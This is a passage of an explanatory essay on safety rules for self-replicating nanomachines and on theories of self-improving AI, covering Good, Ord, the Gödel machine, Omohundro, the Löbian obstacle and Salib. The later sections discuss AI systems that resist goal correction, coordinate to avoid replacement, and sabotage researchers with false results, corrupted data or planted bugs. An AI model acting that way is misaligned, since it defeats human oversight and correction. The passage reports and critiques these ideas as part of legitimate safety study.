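Version 3.7 has a rule that covers this case better because it concerns what the machine can do outdoors. Artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". This separate constraint is the firmest of the rules for replicators. The weaker rule on evolution only discourages it within a self-replicating manufacturing system, and a related guideline discourages mutation outside sealed laboratories. Version 4, which the Foresight Institute issued in 2004, is stricter. Under it, any self-replicating machines should be incapable of evolutionary change, and developers should avoid using such machines except in approved and controlled circumstances.

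The Guidelines also call for designs that limit proliferation and make replicators traceable, and for replication systems that generate audit trails. In practice, each copy might carry an identifier and a record of its parent and its time and place of manufacture. An inspector who found a stray machine could use the record to find the owner to hold responsible and the related machines to recall. Ordinary products already have serial numbers, but a record of descent makes sense only for machines that reproduce. The weakness is that inspectors most need to find the copies whose recorders are broken. They might notice that a plant had used more material than its recorded copies could account for, but they would have no such evidence of a machine that had escaped.

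Rothblatt (2006), in *Alternative Models for Managing Self-Replicating Nanotechnology*, turned the rules into a flowchart. A technology that does not self-replicate is acceptable if it does not endanger workers, the public, the environment or national security. The Guidelines ban self-replicating technology unless it operates in a controlled environment, with replication audits and a responsible party in charge. From version 4 of the Guidelines onwards, developers could score themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule.

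A self-assigned score is weak evidence of safety. Jacobstein hoped the rules would eventually become specific enough for a legal framework, with certified laboratories, random inspections and stiff penalties. He also conceded that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made the Guidelines harder for industry to accept.

### Broadcast architecture

The Guidelines name several safety mechanisms that engineers could build into a replicator. One is to make the replicator depend on outside instructions. In the broadcast architecture, a central computer holds the plans and transmits them step by step to many constructors, which carry out each step without storing it. In Drexler's version, the signal is a pattern of pressure changes. Freitas and Merkle point out that living cells work similarly, in that the nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes,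 simpler structures that follow the messages to make proteins.

When the signal stops, all the constructors stop, including any that the operator has lost track of. The design also removes the usual source of heritable variation, because a constructor of this kind (D without I, in the notation used for von Neumann's automaton) has no description to miscopy.

The safeguard would fail if someone else could send the signal, which is why Jacobstein specifies encrypted instructions. It would also fail if someone gave a constructor a memory and let it record a whole broadcast, because D would then be D + I again. An escaped constructor would keep working while it was within range. A mistake in the central plans would reach every new machine at once, though the operator could also correct it for all of them at once.

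### Vitamin architecture

A replicator with a vitamin architecture needs a part, fuel or substance that does not occur in nature. The name comes from the vitamins that animals need but cannot make. In Freitas and Merkle's example, which combines the vitamin and broadcast architectures, tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces assemble more arms, so their number keeps doubling. They can do this only while people supply ready-made parts, power and control signals.

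If every new machine needs one artificial part and people supply 1,000 parts, the machines can build at most 1,000 more, however fast they work. The suppliers therefore control the growth of the population even if they don't know where the machines are.

A thief could defeat the system by stealing a stock of the part, or a rival manufacturer could make it. The NASA team saw the same weakness in its infertile factories and expected a black market in the missing piece. Machines might also take the part from broken ones, which would let them replace their losses but not increase their numbers. Evolution is a more serious threat, because a copying error could let one machine use a natural substitute, and its descendants could then multiply after all the others had run out. The vitamin architecture is therefore safer if the machines cannot evolve, but it does not itself prevent them from evolving.

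### Termination dates

The Guidelines also suggest programming termination dates into devices. These would be useful in ordinary machines too, but they need more care in replicators. If each machine makes one copy a day and stops 30 days after it is made, the population keeps growing because each machine leaves about 30 copies behind. To end the population, all the machines must inherit the same calendar date or a limit on the number of generations, like the one the NASA team suggested.

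A copying error could delete a shared date, just as it could delete the NASA team's counter. If this happens in one copy in a million, and a single machine has multiplied to about a million by the time the date arrives, there is roughly a 65% chance that at least one copy has lost it.

### Blueprints that errors destroy

The Guidelines recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error randomises it. Suppose the blueprint is the number 6694, in which the third digit describes the termination clock and the others describe the machinery for building and copying. If the machine stores this number unencrypted, an error could change it to 6604, which might describe a replicator that works perfectly but has no termination clock.

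Suppose the machine stores 2718 instead. To read its blueprint, it multiplies the stored number by 4,567, divides by 9,973 and keeps the remainder, which is 6694. If a copying error turns 2718 into 2719, the same calculation gives 1288. All four digits are now wrong, including those for the machinery the next machine would need to reproduce. A real blueprint would be far longer and a real cipher more thorough, but the aim would still be to prevent an error from removing the clock while leaving everything else intact. A cipher that encoded each digit separately would not work, because an error in one stored digit would change only one digit of the blueprint.

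As in von Neumann's scheme, the damage would show up a generation late. The machine that receives the corrupted number can do its job but can't build a working copy of itself, so the error spreads no further.

This prevents evolution, but it also makes harmless errors fatal. Exact copies can still multiply without limit, and a person who has the key can still write a new blueprint. Encryption does make it harder for outsiders to feed a machine false instructions, a danger that had worried the NASA team. Freitas and Merkle report that Freeman Dyson found encryption the most interesting idea in the Guidelines, and that he wondered whether living cells had evolved some kind of encryption to keep viruses from taking them over.

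Because each safeguard has gaps, the Guidelines' supporters wanted to use several at once. If four safeguards each failed independently once in a thousand cases, all four would fail together once in a trillion. Copying errors might be roughly independent, but a designer who wanted a dangerous replicator would leave out all four safeguards. Jacobstein accepted that a skilled and determined adversary could get round most built-in controls. He thought the world might need an "immune system" of machines that detect and disable rogue replicators, but added that an attacker might turn it against itself, as happens in autoimmune disease.

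### A ban on unsafe replicators

Freitas and Merkle wanted more than voluntary guidelines. They argue that nobody should design or build artificial replicators that are not inherently safe, and that national and international law should prohibit them. They call a replicator inherently safe if its design makes it unable to survive mutation or to evolve, and if it does not compete with living things for resources or use them as raw material. The assembler they designed would get its carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene, so it would not need plants or animals.

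Jacobstein uses the same phrase more loosely, for replicators that are safer than those built without layers of controls. To enforce a legal ban, a regulator would have to decide whether a machine can evolve at all under the stricter definition, but only whether it has enough safeguards under the looser one.

Freitas and Merkle support their optimism about safe replicators by pointing out that people have always lived with things that reproduce, and that civilisation depends on them. Yeast makes beer, bacteria make cheese and yogurt, and farm animals and crops provide most other food. In 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly began to produce human insulin with engineered bacteria. Freitas and Merkle also cite a charity that gives livestock to poor families as an example of distributing a safe self-replicating technology.

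The comparison is reassuring, but it is hard to reconcile with the ban. Yeast and cattle mutate, evolve and compete with other organisms for food, so the ban would make artificial replicators like them illegal. If people can manage yeast, a replicator might be acceptable without being inherently safe. Freitas and Merkle could answer that people know from thousands of years of experience how yeast behaves, but would have no such experience with a new kind of replicator. Drexler had found biology less reassuring, remarking that people already have enough trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies.

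### Replication without intelligence

Freitas and Merkle also argue that replication is a much simpler ability than intelligence. The simplest software replicators they know of take between 16 and 808 bits to describe, depending on the definition. Their low estimate for intelligence is a million bits, which, according to the astronomer Carl Sagan, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky thought might be enough if they were all in the right place. By that estimate, an intelligence needs roughly a thousand to sixty thousand times as much information as a replicator. Minsky did not remember making exactly that claim, and his later estimate of a few hundred megabytes would widen the gap to a factor of at least several million.

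They point to a similar gap in computing power. A medical nanorobot might need between a thousand and a billion operations per second, and they estimate that the human brain performs 10 trillion or more. Replication also seems to have evolved more easily than human intelligence. The first replicators may have appeared about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, and human intelligence took at least another 3.5 billion years.

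The figure of 16 bits makes replication look simpler than it is, because the computer running such a short program does almost all the work. A physical machine has to do more of that work itself. Von Neumann's automaton needed about 200,000 squares, even in its abstract form. The argument still holds, because bacteria reproduce without anything most people would call intelligence.

A machine can replicate itself without being intelligent, or be intelligent without replicating, so the two abilities can have separate rules. A replicator with no intelligence cannot plan to avoid being switched off, but it can still overrun its surroundings. Freitas and Merkle concluded that early replicators would have no AI unless somebody deliberately included it, which would make them harder to design and more dangerous. Manufacturers would therefore lose little under a rule against combining self-replication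 with AI.

They also expected replicators to arrive long before AI, which has not happened. They compared how much information it takes to describe each ability, but that comparison is little help in judging how much more a machine with one ability needs to gain the other. For instance, an AI that exists as a computer file needs hardly any extra information to be copyable.

### The 2003 safety study

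For a short time, it seemed Congress might take up these questions. In April 2003 Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil testified to the House Science Committee, and they later advised on amendments to a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The Guidelines supplied some of the wording. The version the House passed in May required a review, within six years, of whether the country needed standards or strategies for safe nanotechnology. The review was to cover subjects including self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption and defensive technologies.

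Freitas and Merkle report that little of this survived in the final law. The law called for one study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for making materials and devices. This changed the question from how to make replicators safe to whether a certain kind of manufacturing would work. Reynolds complained that the study would be pointless if officials read the phrase narrowly, since laboratories had already demonstrated self-assembling devices. Some research on replicator safety went ahead elsewhere. In August 2003 the National Science Foundation announced $1.3 million for a University of South Carolina programme whose topics included the risks of self-replication.

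Meanwhile, regulators and campaigners turned to a more immediate concern, the tiny particles that manufacturers were already putting into products. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, describes these particles' effects on health and the environment as the only nanotechnology policy issue on which a broad consensus was forming.

### Whether anyone needs a free replicator

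In 2004 Drexler himself argued that gray goo had received too much attention. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) summarises their case. A manufacturer doesn't need swarms of free-floating assemblers, because simple robot arms fixed in a factory would do the same work more practically. An arm removed from the factory would be inert. The factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and would need a supply of purified materials.

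Such systems could still expand their productive capacity exponentially, which had been the original attraction of assemblers. Phoenix and Drexler thought the more serious danger was that someone would use this capacity to make non-replicating weapons in enormous quantities. Drexler calls the old scenario "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

Phoenix and Drexler wrote that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, even though their paper might seem to make rules for replicators unnecessary. If they are right that industry has no use for free replicators, a ban would sacrifice very little, which is a better argument for it than the probability of an accident.

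Someone might build such a replicator even without commercial demand. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five abilities that gray goo would need in one tiny package: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying and interpreting its own blueprints, breaking down whatever chemicals it found, and turning them into parts. A factory arm has only the last ability, so nobody could produce gray goo by accident. But the Center thought that a blackmailer might want it, and that some hobbyists might build it for the challenge, as others write computer viruses.

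Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, proposed regulating replicators according to risk. Governments already regulate aircraft this way, leaving kites alone, licensing airliners and restricting ballistic missiles by treaty. A ban on the most dangerous replicators would not deter every criminal, so he still wanted monitoring and defences. Unlike Joy's proposal, the ban would leave law-abiding researchers free to develop those defences.

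### Objections to the Guidelines

Dyson thought the Guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but he did not mind much, because people could relax them later as they had relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA. Relaxing them would depend on someone being willing to gather experience under the strict rules first. Dyson also treated excessive caution as the less harmful mistake, which is more convincing for machines that manufacturers can do without than for machines that would cure diseases.

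Rothblatt objected that nearly half of the Guidelines dealt with self-replication in some way, even though they treated it as unnecessary, uneconomic and therefore unlikely. She also thought the Guidelines' two aims, minimal regulation and very specific rules, were incompatible, because specific rules tend to multiply. She proposed instead an international body, IntelRep, with exclusive worldwide rights over self-replication. Under her plan, member countries would prosecute anyone who infringed those rights and screen customers for signs of misuse. IntelRep could permit replication in open environments, which the Guidelines forbid. The plan would give every replicator a known licensor, but it would need the agreement of governments that had no such machines to regulate.

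Lewis (2009) considered the whole effort premature. Recombinant DNA already existed in 1975, and biologists needed to show that they could use it safely and regulate themselves. Self-replicating nanotechnology was a proposal that most scientists doubted, and it was decades away from being built. None of the basic research due in the next ten years depended on rules about escaping replicators. This is a good reason not to write detailed regulations, because regulators would have to guess at the design of the machines. It is a weaker objection to general principles, such as the ban on replicating in an uncontrolled environment, because these are easiest to follow before the design is fixed.

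Lewis also doubted that the rules addressed the right part of the problem. Kurzweil had argued that an immune system against hostile replicators would have to replicate too. If so, a complete ban on replication would also rule out the defence, and safety would depend on whatever intelligence directed the machines. Lewis thought controlling this intelligence was the more important problem, and would be much harder than controlling the machinery of replication.

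## Theories of machines that redesign themselves, 1965 to 2026

The nanotechnologists wanted replicators that could not change, but another line of theory, which began in the 1960s, concerns machines that redesign themselves. Such a machine might never copy itself, so a limit on the number of copies would not restrain it. Theorists asked whether it would soon surpass its makers, and whether a constraint built into the first version would still be present in the hundredth.

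### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be able to design better machines than people can.
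3. Those machines will be able to design better ones in turn. (Good left this premise implicit.)
4. Therefore there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Quotations often stop there, but the full sentence, which Gizmodo reprints, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

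I. J. Good didn't explain how to make an ultraintelligent machine docile. He didn't call for restraint either, because he thought human survival depended on building one early. He expected such machines to design all later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. His condition that the machine be docile therefore applies to the first one, and he gave no reason to expect that its successors would be docile too.

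The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument to show where an opponent could resist it. Its crucial assumption, which he calls a proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, returns may diminish. In his example, a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains never total more than about 21%, so they would not produce an intelligence explosion.

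Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubted that they would set in so early, because small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He compared Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence because it picks one very successful designer and ignores the people whose work Turing built on.

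He also showed that the argument needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and not a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities would then grow to the extent that they correlate with programming. The argument does not imply that respect for a safety limit would grow too.

### What the returns do to growth

A simple equation shows how much depends on returns. Let *I* be a machine's capability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

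d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*k*.

The exponent *k* describes the returns. If *k* is 1, doubling the machine's capability doubles its rate of improvement. If *k* is 0.5, doubling the capability raises the rate by only about 41%, and if *k* is 2, it quadruples the rate. Starting from *I* = 1, capability grows as follows:

| Time | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
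| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

When *k* is 2, the solution is 1/(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity at *t* = 1. No real machine would reach infinity, because it would run out of some resource first, but the equation could still describe much of its growth.

In the first row, at *t* = 0.1, the three machines are within 1% of one another, and real measurements of AI capability are much rougher than that. By the time the third machine is clearly ahead, little time is left to react. It takes 0.9 units of time to reach 10 and only another 0.09 to reach 100. If returns really are that strong, a rule that took effect only after people had observed an acceleration might come too late.

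### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, so each small gain immediately helps produce the next. In a 2026 analysis, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that a real machine improves in rounds, because people or machines must design, train and test each version before it can help with the next. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

Suppose the machine with *k* = 2 can use its gains only at intervals of 0.1. After ten rounds, at *t* = 1, its capability is about 6 instead of infinite. It exceeds 16,000 after 15 rounds but never becomes infinite. Ord proves that capability stays finite at any finite time, whatever the rate of improvement, if the generation time has a lower limit. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit and the gains add up without limit.

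In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years and then run on the faster computers. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Ord thinks real generation times will stop falling well before zero. A new way of making chips can take decades, and a better way of training a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out soon.

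This makes the most extreme outcome less likely, but it does not make self-improvement safe. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress every year, and that one AI whose goals conflicted with people's could deliberately corrupt all the later ones.

His analysis also suggests that a minimum interval between revisions might work as a separate constraint. It would limit how many revisions could happen in a year and leave time to test each one. But a fixed interval would protect less and less if each revision changed more than the last. In the example above, the first round improves the machine by 10%, while the fifteenth multiplies its capability by about 40.

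### Rewriting only on proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed a much stricter rule in 2003. His Gödel machine, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel, may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Besides the program that does its ordinary work, it has a program that searches for proofs. It also holds a formal description of its own hardware and software, what it knows about its surroundings, and a utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. It proceeds as follows:

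1. The proof searcher considers possible rewrites of the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would lead to a higher expected score than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
3. If it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher too.

The second step is demanding, because the machine might find an even better rewrite if it kept searching. Schmidhuber could therefore show that, if the machine's formal description is correct, every change it makes is the best available according to its utility function.

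Whether a constraint survives in such a machine depends on where its designers put it. If the utility function gives a very low score to any breach, the machine can drop the constraint only by proving that dropping it scores well under the same function. But if the constraint is a separate routine that listens for a stop signal, the machine will delete it upon proving that this would save time and raise its expected score. A proof also doesn't protect against mistakes in the description it relies on. If that description omits a way the hardware can fail, a rewrite that is provably safe may be dangerous in the actual machine.

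Most useful changes to a complex program have no proof that anyone could find. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine and that the practical obstacles were large. Later researchers, including Schmidhuber, replaced the proofs with tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code, and find that an agent's score on programming tasks can be a poor guide to how much its later versions will improve. They therefore judge an agent by how its descendants perform. This is a sensible way to find good coding agents, but it gives up the guarantee that a proof provides, and a programming test shows that an agent has lost a safety constraint only if the test checks for it.

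### Why a system might protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a goal-directed system would preserve its goals even if nobody required it to. It would judge a change to its goals, like any other action, by how well the result served the goals it already had. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves and collects books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning books, it would later destroy what it now values. The agent can foresee this, so it has reason to prevent the alteration. For the same reason, it would take care to keep its love of books when it redesigned itself.

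He expected systems to guard their goals in most cases, but he allowed some exceptions. A very small system might drop part of its goals to save memory. A system might also add a desire for revenge that would use up its resources, and let its enemies see it, to deter an attack.

If he is right, a machine will try to pass on to its next version any constraint that its designers make one of its goals. But the designers also lose the chance to correct mistakes in that constraint. Suppose they tell a machine to minimise reported accidents when they meant actual accidents. A correction would make things worse by the machine's present goal, so the machine has reason to resist it. The argument gives no reason to expect a machine to keep a constraint that people impose from outside, such as a spending limit. The machine might treat the limit as an obstacle for the next version to remove.

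The argument depends on the system having stable goals and foreseeing how a change would affect them. AI systems that learn from examples and rewards may have no stable goals to protect. Even a system that has them may lack the knowledge to build a successor that shares them.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that an agent that relies on proof has difficulty approving a successor that decides things in the same way. An agent that can approve such a successor "tiles", because the pattern can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. The difficulty is surprising because one might expect an agent that trusts its own reasoning to trust the same reasoning in another machine.

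Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a faster successor that uses the same rule and system.

1. The agent must first prove that building the successor is safe, which requires a proof that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. It cannot check those actions one at a time, because the successor will meet situations that the agent has not foreseen. All it knows is that the successor will act only when T proves an action safe.
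3. It therefore needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
4. Since the agent does all its reasoning in T, T itself must supply this principle.

The last step fails because of a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. So if T can prove that statement for every P, it can prove anything, including falsehoods.

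To see why, let P be the false statement "Deleting the stop switch is safe", and suppose T accepts the principle that if T proves P, then P is true. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence, S, which states: "If T proves S, then P is true." T can now reason like this:

1. Suppose that T proves S.
2. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves S.
3. According to S, P follows from exactly that. So T proves P.
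4. By the principle, P is true.
5. The first four steps have shown that if T proves S, then P is true. But this is S itself, so T has now proved S.
6. Since T really does prove S, it also proves P, by steps 2 and 3.

An agent that fully trusted T could therefore prove that deleting its stop switch was safe. To avoid this, it must do without the principle, but then it cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if the successor would be just as safe.

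One way around the obstacle is to give the first agent a stronger formal system that can prove T is reliable, so that it can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only an agent that uses a still weaker system, and after a fixed number of generations no more successors can be approved. The NASA team had wanted to build such a limit into its lunar factories, but here it is an unwanted side effect. Each generation is also a weaker reasoner than the last, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

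*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses a puzzle to show how easily a plausible rule for choosing successors can go wrong. Program X can be asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. A "winner" always says yes to chocolate and accepts only winners. Saying yes to chocolate stands for whatever constraint the designer wants to pass on.

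Suppose X accepts Y whenever the standard axioms of arithmetic prove the statement "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". X will accept every program, good or bad, even though this rule looks careful. If the axioms prove the statement, X accepts Y, and the statement is then true because winners accept only winners. The axioms can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, they also prove the statement itself, for every Y.

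A different rule works, under which X accepts Y only if the axioms prove that Y cannot fail in fewer steps than X. X plainly meets this standard itself, so it can accept an exact copy. It also never accepts a bad successor. X's designer made it say yes to chocolate, so X cannot fail at the first step, and neither can any successor it accepts. X therefore cannot fail within two steps, and the same reasoning extends to any number of steps. The proof assumes that whatever the axioms prove is true. The designer can assume this from outside, and X never has to prove it.

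The obstacle affects some ways of passing on a constraint but doesn't make it impossible. It doesn't directly apply to current AI systems, because their developers choose new versions by testing them and have no formal definition of "safe" to use in a proof. Testing avoids Löb's theorem because it doesn't provide certainty, but even a small chance of failure at each revision adds up over many revisions.

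### A hundred revisions

If each revision of a machine keeps a constraint with probability 0.99, the constraint survives two revisions with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and 100 revisions with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If each revision keeps it with probability 0.999, the chance of surviving 100 revisions is about 0.90, but the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.37.

Copying raises the risk that at least one machine loses the constraint. If ten copies of a machine each go through 100 revisions separately, and the constraint has a 0.999 chance of surviving each revision, the chance that all ten still have it is again about 0.37.

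It would also be hard to show that a method was this reliable. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 revisions lose the constraint, testers would need about 3,000 trial revisions without a loss.

These figures depend on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: revisions are independent, each carries the same risk, and a lost constraint never returns.

Revisions are not independent if they share a method. Suppose the designers' method of carrying the constraint over is equally likely to be perfect or to fail in 2% of revisions. The constraint survives the first revision with probability 0.99, as before, but its chance of surviving 100 revisions is now about 0.57. Surviving all 100 would also be evidence that the method is perfect, raising the probability of that from 50% to about 88%.

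The risk of losing a constraint may also fall over time, since a machine that gets better at design might get better at preserving constraints. If the chance of loss starts at 1% and halves with every revision, the constraint has about a 98% chance of surviving forever. This is the most hopeful case, and it requires the machine to be trying to preserve the constraint.

Selection works in the opposite direction. Suppose the machine produces ten variants at each revision and keeps the one that performs best, and that the constraint slows it down. Each variant has a 1% chance of losing the constraint, and any variant that loses it will outperform those that keep it. The constraint then survives a revision only if all ten variants keep it, and the probability of that is about 0.90. Its chance of surviving 100 revisions is about 1 in 23,000.

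Restoring lost constraints helps a great deal. If a machine loses a constraint in 1% of revisions, but inspectors check it after every revision and restore a missing constraint half the time, it will have the constraint about 98% of the time in the long run. This is a strong reason to repeat safety tests after each revision, and to have people or separate systems carry them out. The calculation assumes, however, that a machine without the constraint will let inspectors restore it, and if Omohundro is right, it might not.

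### Whether a machine would choose to improve itself

In the theories described so far, the machine revises itself without hesitation. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason to expect this, which is that an AI can probably achieve more of whatever it is trying to achieve if it is smarter. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this reason is incomplete because an AI that could improve itself would face the same danger that people face when they build an AI more capable than themselves.

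Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a goal-directed AI would have reason to fear more capable successors, that it would probably recognise the danger, and that several such AIs could together resist improvement. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how such a system would behave, and takes no position on whether it has feelings. He first circulated the argument in 2023, and the Institute for Law & AI reposted the 2024 text in August 2026, so its evidence about AI systems stops at GPT-4.

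Others had made similar arguments. Chalmers suggested that AIs smarter than people might see that creating successors was not in their interests, and he thought a lack of motivation was the thing most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. The economist Joshua Gans built a formal model with a similar result, but Salib thought its assumptions were too strong, including that an AI could improve itself only by creating specialised systems for accumulating power.

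To show why an AI might have reason to fear its successor, Salib imagines one whose makers reward it for producing paper clips. During training it learns to bend metal into the right shape, and comes to value the bending more than the clips. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor finds that casting clips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. The makers would consider this progress, but for the first AI it is a disaster, because a stronger rival now wants the same metal for something else. The first AI might face the same result if it retrained itself instead of building a second system.

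Real systems have picked up goals their makers did not intend. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it had no use for. To prevent this in a successor, an AI would have to identify its own goals among billions of parameters, which people cannot yet do either.

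Omohundro and Salib both assume that a system judges a change by its present goals. Omohundro concluded that such a system would improve itself while protecting those goals. Salib replies that it could not be sure of protecting them and so should wait to improve itself.

The claim is strongest for retraining and weaker for other improvements. An AI could run on faster chips, add memory or use better software tools without changing whatever determines its goals. Salib answers that building better hardware would involve large projects that people might notice, and that a big enough increase in speed could change how a system pursues its goals. He also considers an AI that makes millions of exact copies of itself. If its goal is to bend metal itself, each copy has the goal of doing the bending itself, so the copies are competitors. But if its goal is for metal to be bent by anyone, the copies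 are allies, and Salib can only argue that training is more likely to produce the first kind of goal.

Fear of being replaced could lead an AI to improve itself as easily as to hold back, because waiting is also risky. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that people will soon replace it with a system that does not share its goals. If it does nothing, its goals have a 10% chance of lasting. Building a successor with even a 30% chance of sharing them would be the better bet.

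**Whether it would see the danger in time.** An AI might be able to improve itself before it could understand the risk, or might already know how to make its successors share its goals, which Salib calls solving alignment. He considers every order in which the three abilities could arrive:

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
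| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves without pausing | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High |

Salib expects AIs to become able to recognize the risk of self-improvement first, to improve themselves second, and to solve alignment last, because that seems to be the order of difficulty. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, only a few can build a better one, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the danger well but was not yet much good at AI research. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people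 a chance to solve alignment first.

He also argues that the dangerous orders are less alarming than they look. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI.

The estimates in the table are not entirely consistent. In both the fourth and fifth orders, the AI already sees the risk and can align its successors by the time it can improve itself. It should therefore behave the same way in both, but Salib rates one low and the other high. This inconsistency does not affect the third order, which his prediction depends on.

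A more serious difficulty is that an AI may recognize a risk in general without applying it to itself and acting on it. GPT-4's explanation of the danger shows that it could reproduce an argument from its training material, not that a similar system would refuse to help build a better one. An AI might also improve itself without a clear idea of its own goals, by trying many changes and keeping those that raised a score. Salib sets such cases aside as lucky accidents or as tools used by humans, but the coding agents that Wang and colleagues study already improve in much this way.

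Even a solution to alignment might not help people, because the AI would only need to make its successors share its own goals, whatever they were. An AI with a simple, easily specified goal might manage this sooner than one with something as complicated as human values, and would then have less reason to delay improving itself. Salib's barrier could therefore hold back the AIs that people would most like to see improve.

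**Whether AIs could jointly refrain from improving themselves.** If nine AIs declined to improve themselves, a tenth that went ahead would still determine how fast AI advanced. Chalmers had similarly argued that if the first AI more intelligent than people greatly valued creating better ones, an intelligence explosion might be inevitable. Salib replies that AIs may cooperate more easily than people do. They could show one another their code to prove what they intend, exact copies could predict each other's decisions, and at first there would be very few of them.

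Showing code to other AIs would help only if they could read goals from it, which Salib concedes may be hard. Reading goals from code is also a large part of the alignment problem, so AIs that could do it would be close to removing their reason for restraint.

In any case, people would also have to stop improving AI. AI already helps to write code for new AI systems and run experiments on them, and Ord notes that leading companies talk of handing over more of the work. Progress has not levelled off since Salib wrote. This doesn't refute his prediction, which concerns AIs that decide for themselves. These systems do the work because people assign it, which makes their motives less important. Salib accepts that people might improve AI using systems that are unaware of their own goals, and he calls this a serious danger that deserves close scrutiny.

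He suggests that AIs might stop people too, by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code, damaging their hardware or misleading them with false results. This might prevent people from building a more dangerous AI, but only because existing AIs had already escaped human control. People could not safely rely on this constraint, because the AIs would be enforcing it against them to protect the AIs' own goals, and could drop it as soon as they learned to build successors that shared those goals.

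## Robots that breed and evolve, and what might be owed to them, 2000 to 2026

While theorists argued about machines that redesign themselves, engineers built a few robots that copied themselves and others whose bodies came from artificial evolution. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used a computer simulation to evolve the bodies and controllers of crawling robots. A commercial 3D printer made the parts, but *Toward Growing Robots* recounts that people had to assemble them and add the motors.

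### Robots that copy themselves

Five years later Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University did roughly the reverse, with robots that people had designed but that assembled their own copies (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005, *Self-reproducing machines*). Each robot is a stack of four cubes, which Weiss, in Science News, describes as fist-sized. Each cube contains a motor, a microprocessor and electromagnets for gripping its neighbours, and it swivels along a diagonal so the stack can bend.

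innovations-report's *Simple but seminal* explains the procedure. The stack bends over and puts its top cube on the table. It then fetches more cubes from "feeding stations" and places them on the first. Since it cannot reach over a robot as tall as itself, the unfinished copy helps by standing itself up. The whole process takes about two and a half minutes, according to the paper's caption, which pmokeefe (2005), in *Robotics*, reproduces. People had to keep the feeding stations stocked, and The Engineer adds that the cubes drew their power from the table.

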